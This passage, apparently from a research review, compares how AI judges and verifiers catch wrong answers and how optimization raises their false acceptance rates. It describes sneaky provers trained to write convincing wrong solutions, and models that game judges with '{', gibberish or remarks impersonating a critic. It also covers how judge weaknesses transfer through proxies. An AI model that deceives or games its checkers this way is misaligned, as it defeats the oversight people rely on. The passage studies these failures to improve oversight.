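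A solver first trains only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solver's working so that a verifier can check it, while keeping the solver's answer. In a sneaky role, the translator receives the correct answer and the solver's working, and must write a convincing solution that ends in a wrong answer. It can follow the solver's reasoning if the solver was wrong, or make up a flaw.

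The solver and translator are based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the judge is a verifier based on Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Lee trained the models on 16,000 grade-school problems, half for the verifier and half for the other models, and tested accuracy on another 1,024.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
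| Solver with the helpful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The helpful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. The last row of the table is less informative about the original method, because Kim and Lee changed the models, the training algorithm and several other details when they reproduced it. They suggest their version may have done badly partly because the prover could not reason before writing its solution.

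Keeping the solver's answer also means keeping its mistakes, and the solver gets 43% of the test problems wrong. In the theoretical version of the game, the helpful translator should make even these wrong answers convincing. Kim and Lee note in their proof that both translators are trying to trick the verifier when the solver is wrong.

The training reward reduces this incentive but does not remove it. When the solver is wrong, the helpful translator loses more points the further its score is above average, and a flat 2 points if its score is below average. With four attempts per problem and scores rescaled to unit variance, no score can be more than about 1.7 above average, so even the most convincing wrong answer loses fewer points than an unconvincing one. The errors are partly natural, because the solver is not trained to make them, and partly optimized, because the translator is trained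 on the verifier's scores for them.

One published example shows how similar a sneaky solution can be to a correct one. A librarian lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The correct answer is 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the sneaky translator added 42 twice to get 210 and ended by predicting that the verifier would be convinced. By round 8, it calculated the second day's figure, 126, and gave that as the answer.

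The calculations in the round 8 solution are all correct, but the solution answers a different question. The solver had made the same mistake before its own training, when it was trying to solve the problem correctly.

The helpful translator's round 8 solution contains the same two steps, 42 and 126, and then gives 168 without showing the addition. A judge has to notice the missing step in both solutions and work out which answer it supports. Kim and Lee consider the shorter solutions more legible but did not test them on people.

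### Later tests with people

Other researchers have measured legibility differently. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that Emmons and colleagues defined it as whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, but estimated it with an AI judge. Bhambri and colleagues asked people whether the reasoning was interpretable. Neither measure gives a detection rate, because a person can find a solution easy to follow and still accept a wrong answer, as the paint problem shows.

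In *DecepChain*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 15 people 30 seconds to look at each mathematics solution. The participants trusted solutions from models trained to answer wrongly almost as often as they trusted ordinary ones. But the researchers had told them to judge whether the reasoning looked plausible and not to check it step by step, so the result describes first impressions. People who checked the steps might have rejected many more of the wrong solutions.

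## Why success on natural errors overstates checkability, and when it does not

Researchers have tested judges on wrong answers from all four sources, but have rarely changed the source while keeping the judge, task and measure the same. In the table, "pressure" means anything that favoured errors the judge would miss.

| Study | Source, and who made the error | Pressure | Judge | False acceptance rate or nearest measure | Main flaw |
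|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Natural, a summarization model | None aimed at the judge | Contractors | Found no fault in 46% of all summaries, or 22% with critiques | No list of the real flaws |
| Saunders and colleagues | Planted, contractors | Writers tried to make the flaw slow to recognize | Contractors | Missed the intended flaw in 73%, or 55% with critiques | A judge can miss the flaw and still reject the summary |
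| McAleese and colleagues | Natural, ChatGPT | Earlier training on human ratings | Contractors and AI critics | Raters preferred a model's critique to a human's 62.8% of the time | Only bugs that a person had already caught |
| McAleese and colleagues | Planted, contractors | An AI critic had to miss the bug once in three attempts | Contractors and AI critics | The same preference, more than 80% | The critic had trained on similar bugs |
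| Recchia and colleagues | Natural, GPT-4 | None aimed at the judge | One clinician | 56% | Left out 97 disputed questions |
| Recchia and colleagues | Planted, GPT-4 and experts | Experts tried to fool non-experts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4%, but it failed to name the flaw in 47% | The judge also rejected 62% of correct solutions |
| Michael and colleagues | Assigned, human debaters | Debaters tried to persuade | People | 16% in debate, 40% in consultancy | The two formats ran at different times |
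| Khan and colleagues | Assigned, GPT-4-Turbo | Best of 16 arguments | People | 12% in debate | An opponent always had the right answer |
| Kenton and colleagues | Natural and assigned, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Instructions to persuade | Four models | Higher for natural errors in consultancy | Natural errors probably fell on harder questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Natural and assigned, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None, then instructions to defend a wrong answer | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% natural, 6.1% to 9.1% assigned | Only 47 natural errors |
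| Wen and colleagues | Natural, then optimized, small models | Training on approval | People | 41.0% → 65.1% on stories, 29.6% → 47.9% on programs | The models saw only the start of each story |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Optimized, a sneaky prover | Training against a small verifier | Small verifiers, and people in a pilot | Verifiers scored wrong solutions as high as correct ones; people caught fewer in later rounds | People saw the rounds in order |

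Many of these figures measure different things. McAleese and colleagues' percentages measure preferences, not false acceptance rates, and Saunders and colleagues' 46% and 73% can't be compared even with each other. The clinician's 56% and the 12% in Khan and colleagues' debates come from different subjects and formats, so we can't attribute the gap between them to the source of the errors. The two debate figures, 16% and 12%, are the easiest to compare across studies because both teams used the same kind of story and verified quotations.

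Comparisons within one study are safer, and they do not show that natural errors are the easiest to catch. Kenton and colleagues' judges missed natural errors more often than assigned wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues' judge did too, although the numbers were small. The increase in missed errors in Wen and colleagues' study came after optimization. The narrower problem with natural errors is therefore that they do not show how well a judge will do once some process starts to favour the errors the judge misses.

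### Two formats that change places

Suppose 90% of a model's natural errors are obvious and 10% are subtle. The same judge checks the model's answers in two output formats, A and B.

| Wrong answers | Detection rate in format A | Detection rate in format B |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 98% | 90% |
| Subtle errors | 30% | 60% |
| Natural errors | 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 30% = 91.2% | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87% |

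An experimenter who tests only on natural errors will choose format A, because its false acceptance rate is 8.8%, compared with 13% for format B. But if a producer makes only subtle errors, the judge catches 30% of them in format A and 60% in format B, so the false acceptance rates rise to 70% and 40% respectively.

The ranking of the formats reverses when subtle errors make up more than 8/38, or about 21%, of the wrong answers. This can happen without anyone intending deception. Suppose a model writes n wrong answers to a question, each with an independent 10% chance of being subtle, and a scoring model picks a subtle one whenever there is one. The chance that the chosen answer is subtle is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

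| Wrong answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen one is subtle | Detection rate in format A | Detection rate in format B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 91.2% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 19% | 85.1% | 84.3% |
| 3 | 27% | 79.6% | 81.9% |
| 16 | 81% | 42.6% | 65.6% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 30.1% | 60.0% |

Choosing from three wrong answers is enough to reverse the ranking. A real scoring model would be less reliable than this one, so reversing the ranking would take more than three.

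Reporting results separately for each type of error could solve the problem, but averaging over more natural errors doesn't. Separate results take a lot of data, because 100 natural errors include only about ten subtle ones. The judge would catch about three of those in format A and six in format B, and that difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about 42 subtle errors in each format, and so about 420 natural errors. The experimenter also has to know which errors are subtle before seeing how the judge rates them.

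Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a gap of this kind between two real verifiers. Their task was easier than most judges' because they saw the correct answer to a mathematics problem and only had to decide whether a model's answer matched it. On ordinary answers that a rule-based checker had failed to match, 90% of what each verifier accepted was correct, on average. Their scores imply that each accepted about 1–2% of the wrong answers.

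The researchers then wrote wrong answers designed to exploit the verifiers, for example by opening with an assurance that the answer was correct. One verifier accepted 22.1% of the answers with such openings, and a second accepted 0.2%. The first wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while the second gave its verdict directly. The researchers suggest that a misleading opening can steer the written reasoning.

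### Systematic misses that a producer can find

The ranking reverses only if the judge's misses are systematic, meaning that some wrong answers are reliably more likely to pass than others. Suppose instead that the judge misses 8.8% of all wrong answers through lapses of attention unrelated to the answer. Every wrong answer is then equally likely to pass, so a test on natural errors gives the right miss rate for every producer who gets one attempt. A second independent check would cut that rate to 0.8%.

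Random misses can still be dangerous if the producer is allowed to keep trying. With 20 independent attempts, a wrong answer has an 84% chance of passing at least once. A test in which the judge sees each answer once does not cover this case.

Judges' misses seem to be partly systematic, and different judges share some of them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen3 models on their own verdicts. Each model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou made the models answer without working through the problem first, which kept their accuracy low. Training raised the share of its own answers that the 4-billion-parameter model accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

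Zhou then showed the trained model's answers to judges from the Llama and Gemma families as well as the original Qwen judge. All three accepted the same 581 of the roughly 1,050 wrong answers. If their misses had been independent, they would have all accepted about 497. The excess is fairly small, but it means that requiring three different judges to agree protects less than their separate error rates suggest.

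The producer must also be able to find the judge's weaknesses. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which improved its scores on ordinary answers, and used it to reward a model in training. After about 450 rounds, the model began to submit a single symbol such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted them. The model did not learn to exploit the same verifier without fine-tuning, even though that verifier accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover this flaw.

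*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to estimate this risk before training by weighting each of a judge's misses by how often the model already writes that kind of answer. For one judge, the estimate was fewer than 0.17 rewarded responses per training step, and the researchers decided not to train against it. A wrong answer that the judge would always accept poses no risk if the model never writes it, but a stronger model, or one with more attempts, might write it.

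A producer can find wrong answers that a judge misses without access to that judge, by optimizing against a proxy that misses them too. In Zhou's experiment, training against the Qwen judge raised the Llama judge's false acceptance rate from 48% to 57% and the Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found less transfer between judges. Wrong answers optimized against a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters fooled a Llama judge hardly more than ordinary wrong answers did, while those optimized against larger Qwen judges fooled it to some extent. Evaluators therefore need to measure how far a proxy shares a judge's weaknesses in each case.

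### How optimization exploits a proxy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard account of this process. The researchers needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models to predict the 100,000 comparisons it supplied. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and checked how the gold model scored the results.

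They measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the distribution of optimized answers has moved from the original one. If one picks the best of n answers, the divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

in units called nats. This gives 1.8 nats for the best of 16, 5.0 for the best of 400 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000, the largest number they tried. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in the gold score followed

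R(d) = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n selection, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the proxy.

In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. For selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that value, where the divergence is four times as large. If the score peaked at 16 samples, for example, the gain would be gone at about 4,200. Larger proxies and more training data made the fall less severe. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

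Gao and colleagues' analysis also explains why systematic errors matter. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of real improvement on average. Optimization is then inefficient, but it never lowers the expected gold score. Since the gold score did fall, they concluded that such noise could not be the only cause. They attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had trained on, for which its scores no longer tracked the gold scores.

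The experiment did not measure correctness or false acceptance, and its gold model was an imperfect stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so their formulas may fail for models that can. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work has shown that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n methods.

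More ratings improve performance only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that performance grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this rule, ten times as many comparisons raise the divergence at which optimization stops helping by only about 2.3 nats.

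Zhou and Wang measured false acceptance directly. In Wang's study, fixed judges rewarded a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for its solutions to grade-school problems. In Zhou's study, each judge rated answers from a model of its own size before and after that model's first round of training.

| Study | Judge | False acceptance rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 16.1% | 47% |
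| Wang | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 26.5% | 86% |
| Wang | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.2% | 76% |
| Wang | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 44.9% | 99% |
| Zhou | Qwen3, 8 billion | 44% | 93% |
| Zhou | Qwen3, 14 billion | 60% | 89% |
| Zhou | Qwen3, 4 billion | 65% | 89% |

One solution that fooled Wang's strongest judge contains what looks like an ordinary slip. It correctly gives the numbers of pictures three children drew as 5, 8 and 28, but then adds them up to 31 instead of 41.

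Performance on natural errors was a poor guide to how often these judges would accept wrong answers after training, but it still helped to rank Wang's judges. Across 12 pairs of judge and model, judges that were better at telling correct from wrong solutions at the start tended to be fooled less by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). But in Zhou's study, the judge that was strictest at the start became the most lenient. That comparison covers just three judges, each facing a different model, on 128 problems, so it shows only that the ranking can reverse.

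*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares output formats under the same kind of pressure. A trained critic kept the judge's verdicts informative for longer. By the time training without a critic was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge compared two solutions without a critic.

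The researchers then weakened the judge and added a round in which the solver answered the critic. The judge's accuracy started lower than that of the normal judge with a critic but declined at a similar rate, and the model ended up almost as accurate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. A test on natural errors measures only the starting level.

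### When natural errors are the better test

If a model is trying to do its task and its answers aren't selected for winning the judge's approval, its natural errors are the right sample. Testing with attacks instead would measure how well the judge can check a different producer. In the example with two formats, suppose a share w of all wrong answers comes from a producer that makes only subtle errors, and the rest are natural. Subtle errors then make up 0.1 + 0.9w of the total, so format B is better when w is above about 12%. Format A is the better choice for a user who believes w is far lower and considers all errors equally harmful.

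The choice is harder for models trained on human approval, since this training can change the errors without giving the model an aim to deceive. But in Chuyifei Zhang's experiment, a weak reward did not increase the share of wrong programs that passed the tests. A sensible test would therefore sample natural errors from the model after its training is complete, and again whenever the model changes.

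An accurate model also limits the harm a judge's mistakes can do, because it produces fewer wrong answers to accept. The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou's 4-billion-parameter model was about 84% accurate when it could reason before answering, and after training the judge's acceptance rate was only 8.6 points above that accuracy. Without reasoning, the gap was 73.5 points. But even with reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers. The small gap may matter most to a user who relies on thousands of answers, but the 54% is more relevant to someone worried about a single disastrous answer.

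Planted errors are not always a harder test than natural ones. The bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT were harder for people to catch than the natural bugs in the same study, but many of the contradictions that Teo and colleagues inserted did not fit the surrounding text. Assigned wrong answers can also be too easy to detect, as when GPT-4 argued clumsily for answers it would not have chosen.

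An adversarial test can make a judge look worse than it will be in use. Few people would accept "{" as the answer to a mathematics problem, or the rambling lemonade solution that fooled Kirchner and colleagues' small verifier, so we can infer little about human judges from such weaknesses. Some attackers also have advantages that an ordinary producer lacks, such as the correct answer, thousands of training steps against the judge, or access to its scores.

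A judge can also pass an adversarial test by solving the problems itself, without being good at checking. Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of the optimized wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. If such a judge accepts only answers that match its own, its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its error rate on those problems. That limit is useful for grade-school mathematics, which the judge can mostly solve. For a judge that solves 30% of the problems, the limit is 70%, so the method offers little protection on the tasks it usually cannot solve, where people most need checkability.

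No number of failed attacks can establish soundness. If an attacker submits 300 wrong answers and the judge rejects them all, one can be 95% confident that the false acceptance rate for that attacker is below about 1%, but the judge might still accept kinds of wrong answer that the attacker never tried. Kirchner and colleagues call their own attacks "far from complete".

### A test that separates the sources

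A better experiment would use the same questions for every source of wrong answers. For each question, the experimenter could sample one model until it produced both a correct solution and a natural error. A person or program would plant an error in the correct solution, the model would defend an assigned wrong answer, and a scoring model would choose the most convincing of many wrong solutions. On some questions, judges would see the correct solution instead of a wrong one, so that rejecting everything would not score well. Each judge should see only one version of a question, because someone who has seen the correct solution can spot the error by comparing the two.

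This method leaves out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The experimenter should report how many questions were left out, since the model's most persistent mistakes may be among them.

All versions should have a similar length, layout and tone. To check for remaining traces of their source, researchers could train a classifier on only the wrong solutions to predict where each one came from. Having one model rewrite every solution would make the styles more alike, but someone would then have to confirm that the rewriting had not fixed or changed the errors.

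The experimenter should report the false acceptance rate for each source separately, along with the acceptance rate for correct solutions. A pooled rate would depend on how many wrong answers from each source the experimenter happened to include, just as 91.2% depends on the 90:10 mix in the example.

A single false acceptance rate is not enough for optimized wrong answers either. The experimenter could use a scoring model to choose the most convincing of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 wrong solutions, and plot the judge's false acceptance rate against that number. A flat line would suggest that the judge's misses are random or that the scoring model does not share them. A steep rise would mean that the rate without selection is a poor guide to the rate with it. To distinguish a robust judge from a poorly chosen scoring model, the experimenter needs a second curve in which the judge's own earlier verdicts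 guide the selection. The judge must then evaluate the selected answers again, because some may have been selected only because the judge happened to accept them the first time. Selection also covers only answers that the model already writes, so attacks that retrain the model should have a separate curve.

A judge should get full credit for a rejection only if it names the real flaw, as in Recchia and colleagues' scoring. Two experts could mark the flaws in each wrong solution before the test, then accept any valid description of them. The experimenter should still report all rejections, whatever the reason, because rejecting a wrong answer for a bad reason may still protect the user.

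The basic test has 200 questions, each with one correct solution and four kinds of wrong answer, so it needs 1,000 judgments. At 45 seconds each, they take 12.5 hours. At ten minutes each, they take about 167 hours, slightly more than the human judging took in Wen and colleagues' study. The curves for larger amounts of optimization and second opinions on each item would add to these hours.

The earlier experiments each had some of these parts.

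| Study | Same questions across sources | Matched style | Separate results | Several levels of optimization | Credit for naming the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Yes | Only when a model was the judge | Yes | No | For planted flaws |
| McAleese and colleagues | No | Checked for traces of editing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recchia and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
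| Khan and colleagues | One source only | No | One source only | For model judges | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Partly | Same adviser and instructions | Yes | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Partly | Same model | Yes | Two sets of instructions | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Before and after training | No |
| Kirchner and colleagues | No | Checked with a small classifier | Yes | For verifiers, and in the pilot | No |
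| Zhou | Partly | No | Yes | Before and after training | No |
| Wang | Partly | No | Yes | Throughout training | No |

Among these experiments, only Kirchner and colleagues' flawed pilot followed human judges through more than two levels of optimization. A modest extension would be to repeat it with the rounds in random order and natural errors from the same problems mixed in.
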